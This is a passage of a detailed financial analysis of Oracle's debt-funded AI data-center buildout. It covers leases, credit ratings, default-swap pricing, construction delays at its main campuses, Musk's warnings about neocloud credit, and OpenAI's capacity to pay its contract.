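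The market for CoreWeave's debt supports part of what Musk wrote. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June. In October the cost of insuring its debt reached a record, which implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. But CoreWeave had borrowed another $4.2 billion in September, so lenders were still willing to lend to it shortly before the period Musk described. A spokesperson told Fortune that lenders distinguish between speculative projects and companies with contracts, creditworthy customers and a record of delivering.

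The research firm Gartner also expects a shakeout in which more than 80% of neoclouds may stop operating independently by 2030, according to TechSpot. That figure would include companies that a rival buys and keeps running, so the forecast is milder than a prediction of mass failure.

Musk's October post suggests that the delays he described in November would hurt neoclouds most. They may have to borrow more while they wait for a late data center to open, at a time when lenders are least willing to help, whereas a company with other income can wait. By the test in Musk's October post, Oracle is better placed than the neoclouds because it has a software business, and investors bought $10 billion of its notes the following month.

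### Musk's interests

Musk also competes in this market. SpaceX owns xAI, a rival of OpenAI that develops the Grok models, and SpaceX is borrowing heavily to buy chips. In the October post, Musk wrote that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs and could still borrow because it had an investment-grade credit rating and income from rocket launches and Starlink satellite internet. He expected SpaceX to repay most of the debt early (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*).

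The announcement seems to have been premature. Bloomberg reported at the time that the parties were still discussing the price. Apollo and Goldman Sachs did not announce that they had priced the notes until 20 November, the day before Musk warned of a cash shortage, and by then the total had grown to about $44 billion. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that investors had wanted to buy more than was on offer. Lenders evidently still had money for a borrower they trusted, which fits Musk's October post better than the idea of a general shortage.

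The timing also invites suspicion, because SpaceX had already priced its own notes and could benefit if nervous lenders charged its rivals more. But SpaceX also had reasons to want calm markets. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) reports that it had arranged that equipment financing by 4 December, so it may still have been negotiating when Musk posted. Oracle has named xAI as a customer, so Musk also has reason to want Oracle to finish its data centers. In October, he denied that SpaceX intended to buy struggling neoclouds, which would be cheaper if lenders abandoned them.

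SpaceX could itself face the problem Musk described. Under the financing plan, an Apollo affiliate buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, and the leases are due to start when the equipment arrives in the first half of 2027. If power or cooling isn't ready by then, SpaceX will be leasing chips it can't yet use to earn revenue.

Musk's building plans are hard to reconcile with his warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* gives his target as 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Growing sevenfold to 10 gigawatts means adding more than 8, over two-fifths of what S&P expects all US and Canadian data centers to add that year. Musk may believe SpaceX can build faster than everyone else. But if he is right about how hard building is, his own target is among those investors have most reason to doubt.

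### Whether Oracle answered Musk

Musk's post of 21 November came a day after Oracle's statement and did not mention the company. The statement circulated again on 23 November, and anyone who first saw it then could easily have mistaken it for a rebuttal to Musk. Neither Oracle nor Larry Ellison, its co-founder and chairman, appears to have replied to him publicly by early December.

Oracle and Musk could both be right, because Oracle was describing money it had already arranged for its own plans, while Musk was asking how the whole industry would pay for unplanned delays.

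## Why lenders and analysts doubted Oracle

Lenders had doubts about Oracle long before it declared itself fully funded. They get back only the loan and the interest, however well the borrower does, so they worry more than shareholders about what could go wrong. In August, Ranganathan's *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* quoted Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, whose office helps invest public employees' pensions. Briner said Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had "bet the company" a few times and succeeded, but that this was "always uncomfortable for bond investors".

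### What Oracle owes

Oracle's borrowings and lease liabilities reportedly totaled $169.1 billion on 31 August 2026. Most of that is borrowing, which grew by 17% in the six months to November 2025, according to Oracle's balance sheet, and by another 20% in the next six months. The lease liabilities are rent that Oracle owes on property it can already use.

On top of this, Oracle has $288 billion of leases that have yet to begin. Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability when the owner makes the property available. Until then, Oracle must disclose the commitment in the notes to its accounts but doesn't count it as debt, even though the contract is already binding.

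Oracle won't record the full $288 billion in rent when the leases start, because accountants discount payments due in later years. The leases run for 15 to 19 years. If Oracle paid the rent evenly over 17 years, at about $17 billion a year, and discounted it at 7%, the liability would be about $165 billion. Adding that would almost double the $169.1 billion, even if Oracle borrowed nothing more.

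Customers' contracts are much shorter than Oracle's leases, lasting up to five years. Andrew Chang, who covers Oracle at the credit rating agency S&P, called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk". If a customer leaves after five years, Oracle will still owe 10 to 14 years of rent, or at least two-thirds of the total if the rent stays the same each year. David Gonzales, an analyst at the rival agency Moody's, pointed out that Oracle can't sell these data centers or pledge them as security for a loan, because it doesn't own them.

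Rating agencies measure leverage as the ratio of a company's debt to its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Oracle's debt in May was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, by Ranganathan's account, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each had a ratio below 1. The investment firm Algebris wrote in June that those four were "aggressive but defensible" and that Oracle was not. Even 4.3 may understate Oracle's debt burden, because the company buys so many chips and EBITDA excludes the cost of their wearing out.

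Oracle is not the only hyperscaler spending more than it takes in. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest, including SpaceX, in both 2026 and 2027. But most of Oracle's rivals started with far less debt relative to their size. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) reports that S&P also expects Oracle to do worse than these rivals in a downturn, because they can use more of their computers for their own services.

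### The interest bill

Oracle's interest expense rose 35%, from $1.06 billion in the quarter ending November 2025 to $1.43 billion in the quarter ending August 2026, according to the company's results listed on Google. It totaled $5.1 billion over the four quarters. Operating income grew at almost the same rate, so interest equaled about 21% of it in every quarter. On that evidence, Oracle can comfortably pay its interest. Interest expense also stopped rising over the summer, when Oracle raised money mainly from shareholders.

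The notes that Oracle sold in November will raise its interest expense again, by roughly $200 million a quarter, and Oracle will probably have to pay higher rates when it replaces older, cheaper bonds.

In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, the accounting professor Koharki (2026) argued that S&P's forecasts understate Oracle's interest costs. S&P expects Oracle's debt to increase by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%. For both to be right, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter while its finances got weaker. Some of the gap may arise because S&P counts certain lease obligations as debt, while part of their cost may appear as rent rather than interest. If Koharki is right, though, S&P's forecast of Oracle's free cash flow is also too high, because interest reduces it.

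### What bond investors charged

Bond investors demand a credit spread from companies, which is extra yield over US government bonds for the risk of not being repaid. An existing bond usually pays fixed interest, so investors offer less for it when they become more worried about repayment. Peck reported that Oracle's bonds maturing in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar in late September. At that price, a bond that pays $6 a year on $100 of debt would earn a buyer 7.8% a year from interest alone. Long-dated bonds also lose value when interest rates rise generally, so doubts about Oracle may not explain the whole discount.

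Oracle's bonds yielded 7–8% in August, which Ranganathan described as normal for companies below investment grade. Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds yielded 2.5–3.5%, although bonds with different currencies or maturities aren't directly comparable.

Credit default swaps allow a cleaner comparison. They insure a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. By early August, the yearly fee for insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years had reached $215,000 (215 basis points), the highest in 18 years, compared with about $80,000 for its peers.

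Analysts can turn these fees into a rough probability of default. They commonly assume that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. Dividing 2.15% by 0.6 gives a 3.6% chance of default each year, or about 16% over five years. The same calculation gives about 6% for Oracle's peers. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of swaps want a profit for taking the risk. Banks that have lent to the developers of Oracle's data centers may also buy swaps on Oracle to protect themselves, which would raise the price.

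The fee for insuring Oracle's debt was still above 200 basis points in September, by Koharki's account, and it rose again on 24 September on news about a New Mexico data center. It went much higher after Oracle's November statement. It reached 356 on 25 November, according to Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and 385 on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

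### The credit ratings

S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. Investment grade runs from AAA down to BBB- at S&P and Fitch, and from Aaa down to Baa3 at Moody's. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk". S&P rates Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA, according to *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026). Oracle is seven notches below Amazon.

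| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Latest decision | What could lead to a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, one notch above junk | Stable | Cut from BBB on 9 July 2026 | Leverage staying above 4.5; no path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029; a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or the AI industry |
| Moody's | Baa2, two notches above junk | Negative | Unchanged on 2 November 2026 | Concerns behind the negative outlook: the size of the spending, uncertain financing and reliance on OpenAI |
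| Fitch | BBB, two notches above junk | Stable | Unchanged on 2 November 2026 | Leverage staying above 3.5, or above 4 with rent included (limits given in February) |

S&P admitted in July that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required", PPC Land reported. S&P had expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle was now forecasting as much as $95 billion. S&P therefore predicted free cash flow of about minus $42 billion for the year.

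In May, Chang put Oracle's leverage at 3.6, using S&P's own method, and expected it to peak at 4.4 over the following two fiscal years, just below the limit of 4.5. At 4.4, a shortfall of just over 2% in Oracle's earnings would bring leverage to the limit. S&P made that forecast before Oracle's November sale, which raised half of its money from shares, so Oracle may now have slightly more room. A brief breach also wouldn't be enough for a rating cut.

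PPC Land reported that S&P includes $260 billion of future leases in its debt calculation, along with $13 billion of commitments, mainly for electricity. S&P can't have included the full amount in the ratios Chang gave, because Oracle's leverage would be above 10. S&P probably adds each lease as it begins. If so, every new data center will raise Oracle's leverage until the site earns enough to offset the rent.

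PPC Land gives fiscal 2029 as S&P's deadline for Oracle to reach positive free cash flow, but Koharki gives 2028. The earlier deadline would be harder to meet, because Oracle expects positive free cash flow only in the second half of fiscal 2028 and could still have a deficit for the whole year.

S&P's analysts acknowledged on a call in July that Oracle's current finances don't meet the usual standard for investment grade. They described Oracle as a "show me" story with limited visibility and called AI computing a "no moat business", meaning that Oracle has no lasting advantage over its competitors. They kept Oracle's rating at investment grade because they expect the AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. Koharki accepts that an agency can give a company time to prove itself, but doubts that S&P has good grounds for its forecast.

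Moody's estimated in November that Oracle's whole AI program could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased sites, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's put free cash flow for the year to August at minus $35 billion, compared with about minus $29 billion by Oracle's measure. Moody's usually deducts dividends, which probably explains most of the difference. In February it said Oracle's leverage ratio could temporarily approach 5, and it has not cut the rating.

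Fitch also left Oracle's rating and stable outlook unchanged, even though Oracle's simple ratio of 4.3 in May was already above the limit of 3.5 that Fitch had set in February. Fitch may calculate the ratio differently or regard the excess as temporary.

### What losing investment grade would cost

Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and Oracle had $117 billion of them in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index in July, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). If Oracle dropped out, funds that track the index would all have to sell Oracle's bonds at about the same time. Buyers would probably insist on low prices, which would make new borrowing more expensive for Oracle.

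One more cut by S&P wouldn't be enough for Bloomberg to class Oracle as junk, because Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Moody's or Fitch would also have to lower Oracle by two notches. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said at the end of July that a second agency might put Oracle on the lowest investment grade by the end of the year, but she considered a fall to junk a "medium-term risk" rather than an immediate one.

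Some of the costs of a downgrade are written into contracts. The interest on a $10 billion credit line depends on Oracle's credit rating, Ranganathan reported. The $14 billion of debt that finances the Michigan data center is also tied to that rating, even though Oracle didn't issue the debt. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data center leases and make short-term borrowing harder or more expensive.

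Electricity suppliers also care about a data center operator's credit, because a utility that builds power lines for a data center could be left with the bill if the operator fails. Weeks before S&P's July decision, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

### The Project Jupiter loans

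In September 2026 these doubts spread to debt that Oracle hadn't issued, the about $18 billion that developers of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, had borrowed against Oracle's promised rent. Over the summer, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses when it believes events outside its control may excuse it from meeting an obligation on time.

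The notice, which became public on 24 September, reserved Oracle's right to delay its rent without canceling the lease, Peck reported. Oracle said the project was still on schedule. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets took the notice as a sign that Oracle now saw more risk in the project. Investors also demanded higher yields on notes that financed other data centers leased to Oracle, though the increase had partly reversed by the end of the day.

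Within days, Insider Monkey's *Oracle’s AI Expansion Faces a New Test as Data Center Costs Rise* linked growing concern about Oracle's financing to the price of the Jupiter loans. Dealers reportedly quoted them at about 89 cents on the dollar. If the banks had sold all the loans at that price, they would have lost about $2 billion. These were quotes rather than completed sales, and few loans may have changed hands. The discount more likely reflected buyers' worries about the site or the rent than a general rise in interest rates, because banks usually charge a floating rate on construction loans.

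Oracle wouldn't have to cover the banks' losses, but it could still suffer. Banks often sell part of a large construction loan to free up money for the next one. At 89 cents on the dollar, they must either sell at a loss or keep the loan, and keeping it leaves them less to lend to the developer of Oracle's next data center.

New loans could also become more expensive. A buyer who pays 89 cents on the dollar for a loan with four years left gains 11 cents if the developer repays in full, which adds about three percentage points a year to the interest. Lenders who can earn that much on an existing loan will want a similar return on a new one. An extra three points on another $18 billion of loans would cost a developer $540 million a year, which it would try to recover by charging Oracle higher rent. Oracle's cap on share and debt sales would not limit that cost.

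Some of Oracle's bondholders had reason to welcome the notice. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that a company wouldn't want to pay rent on a project that didn't yet exist. Postponing rent leaves Oracle more cash to pay its bondholders, but it leaves the developer less to pay its banks. The more freely Oracle uses this protection, the less reason other banks have to lend against its future leases.

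### Why others thought the debt was bearable

Fitch gave the most detailed reply to the sceptics. In November it judged that Oracle's cash and securities of more than $37 billion, plus the $20 billion it was about to raise, would cover its near-term capital expenditure, according to Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Oracle's debts mature over a long period, the last in 2066, and Fitch expected the company to refinance the roughly $10 billion due in fiscal 2028.

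Fitch's figures suggest that Oracle has more financial room than this year's fundraising alone would indicate. If Oracle's operations and spending continue roughly as they did over the summer, it will need about $29–39 billion between September 2026 and December 2027, when it expects free cash flow to turn positive. If Fitch counted the cash as of the end of August, Oracle would have $57 billion to cover that, leaving $18–28 billion for dividends, debt repayments and unexpected costs. But Oracle's spending could grow faster, as it did in fiscal 2026.

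The software business is another reason for confidence. In fiscal 2026, software support alone brought in nearly four times as much as Oracle's latest annual interest bill. Oracle (2026) reported a company-wide operating profit of $20.6 billion that year, up 17%. But software will matter less as the AI business grows. S&P expects cloud infrastructure to rise from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028.

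Some professional bond investors thought the price of Oracle's bonds made up for the risk. Chalfin and Pugh (2026) of the research firm CreditSights raised their recommendation on the bonds to "outperform" in *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts*. Such a recommendation can reflect a low price even when the company is risky, and Oracle's bonds fell sharply a few months later. David Brown of the investment firm Neuberger Berman, which holds Oracle bonds, agreed in August that Oracle had "the most strained balance sheet within the sector", but he expected it to protect its investment-grade rating. Oracle's heavy use of share sales since then supports that view.

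The backlog is the main reason to expect Oracle's debts to become easier to carry. At $664 billion, it is about $207 billion more than Oracle's borrowings, lease liabilities and future leases combined. Fitch expects the backlog to lift Oracle's revenue above $180 billion in 2029 and expects capital expenditure to fall significantly that year. Oracle now asks customers for prepayments, which S&P sees as a sign of more cautious management.

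However, Oracle must also use that revenue to pay for chips, electricity, staff and taxes. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at the investment firm Brown Advisory, was wary of relying on "revenue yet to come", especially from customers that don't generate cash themselves. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommended selling Oracle's shares, thought investors were too ready to assume the data centers would open on time.

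## Would construction delays leave Oracle short of cash?

Musk's argument applies to Oracle only if Oracle has to pay for a data center long before the site earns money. Doug Kehring, then Oracle's finance chief, told analysts in December 2025 that it didn't. He said Oracle pays nothing on its leases "until the completed data centers and accompanying utilities are delivered to us", according to Fortune (2025). He also said most of Oracle's capital expenditure went on equipment, which it bought "very late in the data center production cycle", according to The Stack. Oracle could then install the equipment for a customer already under contract and start charging soon afterward.

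If Kehring was right, a late building should hurt the developer more than Oracle. The developer would have to carry its construction loan for longer without rent. Oracle would earn its revenue later than planned, but it wouldn't yet have spent billions of dollars on chips that nobody could use.

### When the rent starts

The lease for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, doesn't fit Kehring's description. Blue Owl owns the developer and has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent during construction and is responsible for the project's debt costs, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its investment during construction, or about $270 million, and should earn around 11%, or $330 million, once the campus is complete.

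The debt could cost Oracle much more than that. If the roughly $18 billion of loans carried 7% interest, they would cost $1.26 billion a year once the developer had borrowed the full amount. Including Blue Owl's return, Oracle would pay about $130 million a month for an unfinished site that brought in no revenue. The current figure is probably lower, because developers usually draw construction loans in stages and may add the interest to the loan. Oracle can afford such sums, which are little more than 1% of the $9.5 billion a month it spent on capital expenditure over the summer.

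The force majeure notice therefore gives Oracle less relief than a rent holiday would. If the campus misses its 2028 opening date, Oracle can keep paying the lower rent for longer, but Blue Owl will still receive the higher rent for as many years as planned. The gap between Blue Owl's two rates of return is worth only about $60 million a year. Reuters' source also said Oracle can't end the lease under any circumstances.

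Responsibility for electricity matters more. Kehring's phrase "accompanying utilities" implied that Oracle would pay only for a building with working power. But Reuters' source said the New Mexico contract makes Oracle responsible for securing the power. If the developer finished the building and Oracle had no electricity for it, the developer could argue that it had done its part and was owed the full rent. Oracle would then have to show that the lack of power was beyond its control.

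New Mexico may be an exception, since Oracle plans to generate electricity on site rather than take it from the grid. Oracle's other leases could still follow Kehring's rule. But in a filing quoted by TechRadar, Oracle expected the $248 billion of leases it had signed by November 2025 to begin between December 2025 and the end of fiscal 2028. Most of that period comes before Oracle expects positive free cash flow. A finished building without power would add to Oracle's costs during that time but not to its revenue.

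### When Oracle pays for the equipment

Kehring's claim about equipment has better support. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts in Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene between June and August 2026, and that its customer now takes 24 hours to accept new systems. Oracle can evidently turn equipment into revenue quickly where the building and power are ready. It also opens large campuses in phases over many quarters, so it doesn't have to buy all of a site's chips at once.

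Buying equipment late protects Oracle only from delays it learns about early. Oracle has months to postpone its order if a builder falls behind on the foundations, but the chips may already be in the building when the cooling system fails its final tests. Musk was describing this later stage, when a company has its computers but can't get them running. Because memory is so scarce, Oracle may also accept equipment before a site is ready.

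Customers would bear part of the cost of idle equipment because they have prepaid for or supplied some of it. Magouyrk said in September that some suppliers also let Oracle pay for capacity as its customers pay. Those suppliers might have to wait to be paid if a site was late. But if a contract also set a final payment date, Oracle could owe the money before it had any revenue from the equipment.

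### Progress at the five main campuses

Oracle has finished most of Abilene. Its other four large campuses are at much earlier stages, and the two with the most visible problems have trouble with power rather than buildings.

| Campus | Planned dates | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | First chips in June 2025; no date given in September for the last two buildings | Six of eight buildings delivered; Oracle reports no delay |
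| Shackelford County, Texas | First of ten buildings in the second half of 2026; the rest by the end of 2028 | First systems due between September and November; on schedule, according to Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | No opening date given in September | Building on track, according to Oracle; application for the power line restarted |
| Michigan | No opening date given in September | Financing in place; no capacity delivered by the end of August |
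| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2028 | On schedule, according to Oracle; problems with the gas supply and an air permit still pending |

Oracle had 200 megawatts running at Abilene in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported. By September it had delivered 618 megawatts, three-quarters of the total. Bloomberg reported in March that Oracle and OpenAI had shelved an expansion there, and Oracle replied that none of the site's planned capacity was late. Both could be true. A canceled expansion would strain Oracle's cash less than a late one, provided Oracle hadn't yet bought the chips.

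The Shackelford campus, which Vantage Data Centers is building in Texas, will show whether Oracle can repeat this elsewhere. Oracle's plan to deliver the first systems there by the end of November matched the schedule in TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026). The last buildings could open as late as December 2028, seven months after fiscal 2028 ends. Even if everything goes to plan, Oracle may still be buying equipment for the campus after its cash flow is supposed to turn positive.

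In Wisconsin, the local utility told investors in July that the Port Washington project was on schedule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026). A week later, state regulators revoked an earlier decision that the application for the site's power line was complete. The line would cost $1.4 billion, according to Tomich's *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (2026). The transmission company, ATC, had to restart a six-month process and filed a revised application by mid-September, according to Kiefer's *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (2026). A decision is therefore unlikely before March 2027, and ATC would then have to build the line. Magouyrk said on the September call that the data center itself was on track, but finishing it on time would help little if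 it then had to wait for electricity.

Magouyrk also described New Mexico as "definitely on track", two weeks before news of the force majeure notice. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported problems with the pipeline that would supply gas for the campus's fuel cells. The 2028 target may also include an earlier delay. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. It didn't name the sites, but the data-center researcher Jonathan Koomey considered Project Jupiter a likely candidate, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Oracle's collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits*. Oracle said that no site it needed for its contractual obligations was late, but a site can meet its contract deadline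 and still open later than Oracle first hoped.

More broadly, Magouyrk argued that Oracle has many sites and doesn't expect all of them to open on time. He said that a plan that required everything to go right would be "a bad plan", and that Oracle had backup options. He also said that New Mexico and Wisconsin wouldn't affect Oracle's revenue or earnings forecasts for fiscal 2027.

This is a good reason not to worry about one late building, but it is less reassuring about fiscal 2028, when Oracle expects its cash flow to turn around. Magouyrk said the New Mexico and Wisconsin sites were around a gigawatt each, and Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts by May 2028. Oracle may not have counted on the full capacity of both sites by then, but it would need a lot of spare capacity elsewhere to replace them.

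### The cost of a three-month delay

The cost of a delay depends on whether Oracle has already bought the chips. Suppose a three-month delay affects $28.5 billion of equipment, equal to three months of Oracle's spending at $9.5 billion a month. If the equipment would earn back its cost in four years, after rent and running costs, Oracle would lose about $600 million of income for each month of delay. Four years is plausible for contracts lasting up to five years.

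Rent adds to the cost of a delay if Oracle has already taken over the building. Oracle's future leases would cost about $17 billion a year. If they cover roughly the seven gigawatts it plans to add, three months' rent on 850 megawatts, the amount Oracle delivered over the summer, would be about $500 million.

| Billions of dollars, rounded | Delay before Oracle buys the chips | Delay after Oracle buys the chips |
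|---|---|---|
| Equipment paid for but not usable | 0 | 28.5 |
| of which Oracle's own money | 0 | 18.0 |
| Income lost over three months | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rent on a building Oracle can't use | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total loss | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The total losses from a delay are similar whether or not Oracle has already bought the chips, because it had always planned to buy the equipment. But the timing of the purchase affects how much cash Oracle has in the meantime. If it hasn't bought the chips, it can keep up to $18 billion of its own money for another three months. Otherwise, that money is tied up in idle machines, along with about $10 billion from customers.

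The $18 billion is nearly all of the $20 billion Oracle raised in its November sale, while the $2.3 billion loss is a little over a tenth. A six-month delay would double that loss to $4.6 billion, still less than a quarter of the sale. But Oracle already plans to spend the $20 billion, so it would have to cover even these smaller losses from its other cash.

The $9.5 billion a month probably overstates what Oracle will spend during the rest of fiscal 2027. Its forecast of $90–95 billion for the year leaves about $7 billion a month after the summer, and Oracle's own share should be no more than $5.8 billion a month. The example also assumes that Oracle loses cash income on all the equipment, although customers prepaid for part of it.

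The table leaves out the possibility that chips could become more expensive while Oracle postpones buying them. A price rise of just over 6% on $28.5 billion of equipment would cost Oracle as much as the $1.8 billion of lost income. Magouyrk said Oracle was charging customers more as component prices rose, but it may not be able to do that under contracts it has already signed.

Oracle could probably also install chips it had already bought at another site and rent them out there, because demand is strong. Customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs over the summer, and they paid 20% more when they renewed contracts. But Oracle would need a building with enough spare power and cooling, and the industry is short of those.

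### Late revenue and Oracle's debts

Lenders could react to a delay well before Oracle ran out of cash. In October, Morgan Stanley warned that delays to some of Oracle's large projects could postpone its data-center revenue and affect its debt position, Eastmoney reported.

Late revenue raises leverage because Oracle's earnings fall short of the forecast while its debts stay the same. S&P forecast Oracle's leverage at just below the level that could lead to a rating cut. Oracle's EBITDA was running at about $46 billion a year in the summer, so a shortfall of about $1 billion would have been enough to reach that level. The three-month delay in the example costs $1.8 billion or more. Oracle has probably gained some room since then, and a brief breach wouldn't be enough for a cut. Still, a delay that Oracle could easily pay for might bring it close to a junk rating from S&P.

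Delays can also make finished sites harder to refinance. If one Oracle campus is late, lenders may demand a higher return on the others, even those already earning rent. By April 2026, banks had sold all but $1 billion of the $38 billion of loans for the Vantage campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, according to TechRepublic. By September, dealers were quoting the New Mexico loans well below face value. Oracle doesn't owe either set of loans, but it needs developers to be able to borrow for its next sites.

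After the force majeure notice, KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader said that other companies might have similar problems but that Oracle would suffer more from them. He said Oracle was in "the most tenuous of cash positions of all the major hyperscalers", Wheatley reported. If a site opens six months late, a richer company has lower profits for a while, but Oracle may also have to persuade lenders that the rest of its plan still works.

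### 2027 and Oracle's timetable

Musk predicted a cash shortage in 2027. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half* (2026) reports that Oracle expects positive free cash flow in the half-year starting in December 2027. That would make 2027 a difficult year for a construction delay, because its first eleven months come before that half-year. Free cash flow could also be negative in December, because the forecast is for the half-year as a whole.

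Oracle can probably get through 2027 even if its new sites are late. It will need an estimated $29–39 billion of the $57 billion in Fitch's figures by December 2027. That estimate includes almost no extra income from sites that open after August, so it is already close to what Oracle would need in a serious delay.

Dividends would use some of the remaining $18–28 billion. Oracle (2026) declared a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share in September. At that rate, on about three billion shares, five dividends between October 2026 and October 2027 would cost $7.5 billion. Oracle would then have roughly $10–20 billion left, if it could refinance its maturing debts. It might also need some of that as collateral for Port Washington. The Financial Times reported that Wisconsin's rules could require more than $7 billion, but Oracle is challenging the requirement and might be able to provide a bank guarantee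 instead of cash.

The greater risk is that delays continue into 2028. On the same assumptions, Oracle would use up another $2.4–3.0 billion, including dividends, for every month after December 2027 that its cash flow stayed negative. The $10–20 billion would last about four to eight months. Oracle would have to act sooner because it can't let its cash fall to zero, and a large collateral payment in Wisconsin would shorten the time further.

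A delay before Oracle buys the chips could upset the forecast differently. If Oracle moved $18 billion of its own purchases from autumn 2027 to early 2028, it would end 2027 with more cash than planned. But the spending would then fall in the half-year when Oracle has promised positive free cash flow, and could easily make that cash flow negative. The delay wouldn't leave Oracle short of cash, but Oracle would have missed the target it asked investors to judge it by.

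The funding plan can therefore cover a building that is finished late if Oracle hasn't yet bought the equipment for it, and probably a delay of a few months at one or two campuses even if it has. The plan can't cover power problems that leave paid-for chips idle at several campuses well into 2028.

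## Does the plan hold if OpenAI or suppliers fall short?

Oracle could open every campus on time and still not recover its costs, because its plan also depends on customers paying for the computing power and suppliers waiting for part of their money. OpenAI's payments matter most because it has promised Oracle more money than any other customer has, and it spends far more than it earns.

### OpenAI's share of the backlog

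Oracle doesn't publish OpenAI's share of its backlog, and capefearadvisors found no breakdown by customer in Oracle's filings or either company's statements. If the contract is worth about $300 billion and OpenAI has used little of it, it makes up 45% of the $664 billion backlog and made up 57% of the $523 billion that Oracle reported in December 2025. Bank of America's estimate of more than half may include other OpenAI contracts, such as the one for Abilene.

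The share appears to be falling because Oracle has signed other large customers. Its finance chief named Meta and Nvidia among them on the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025. Even so, in June SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted an analyst who thought Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket", because OpenAI was no longer the clear leader in AI.

OpenAI has paid Oracle little so far compared with what it has promised. No customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so Oracle earned less than $6.7 billion from OpenAI that year. The new contract averages $60 billion a year, about nine times that limit. Even a perfect payment record would be weak evidence that OpenAI can afford the sums due from fiscal 2028.

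### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). But its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

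OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The 2027 figure assumes that revenue triples, from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

That forecast looks demanding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. Its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections. To reach $105 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have to average more than twice its current rate throughout 2027. Investors also have reason to be careful with its figures. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reported that the $50 billion rate OpenAI disclosed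 in October was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before.

Investors have so far covered OpenAI's losses. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $11 billion on 6 November, and the November round could bring in up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In December OpenAI was still trying to complete that round and had given investors more time. It also plans to borrow, but borrowing is expensive because the major agencies haven't given it a credit rating.

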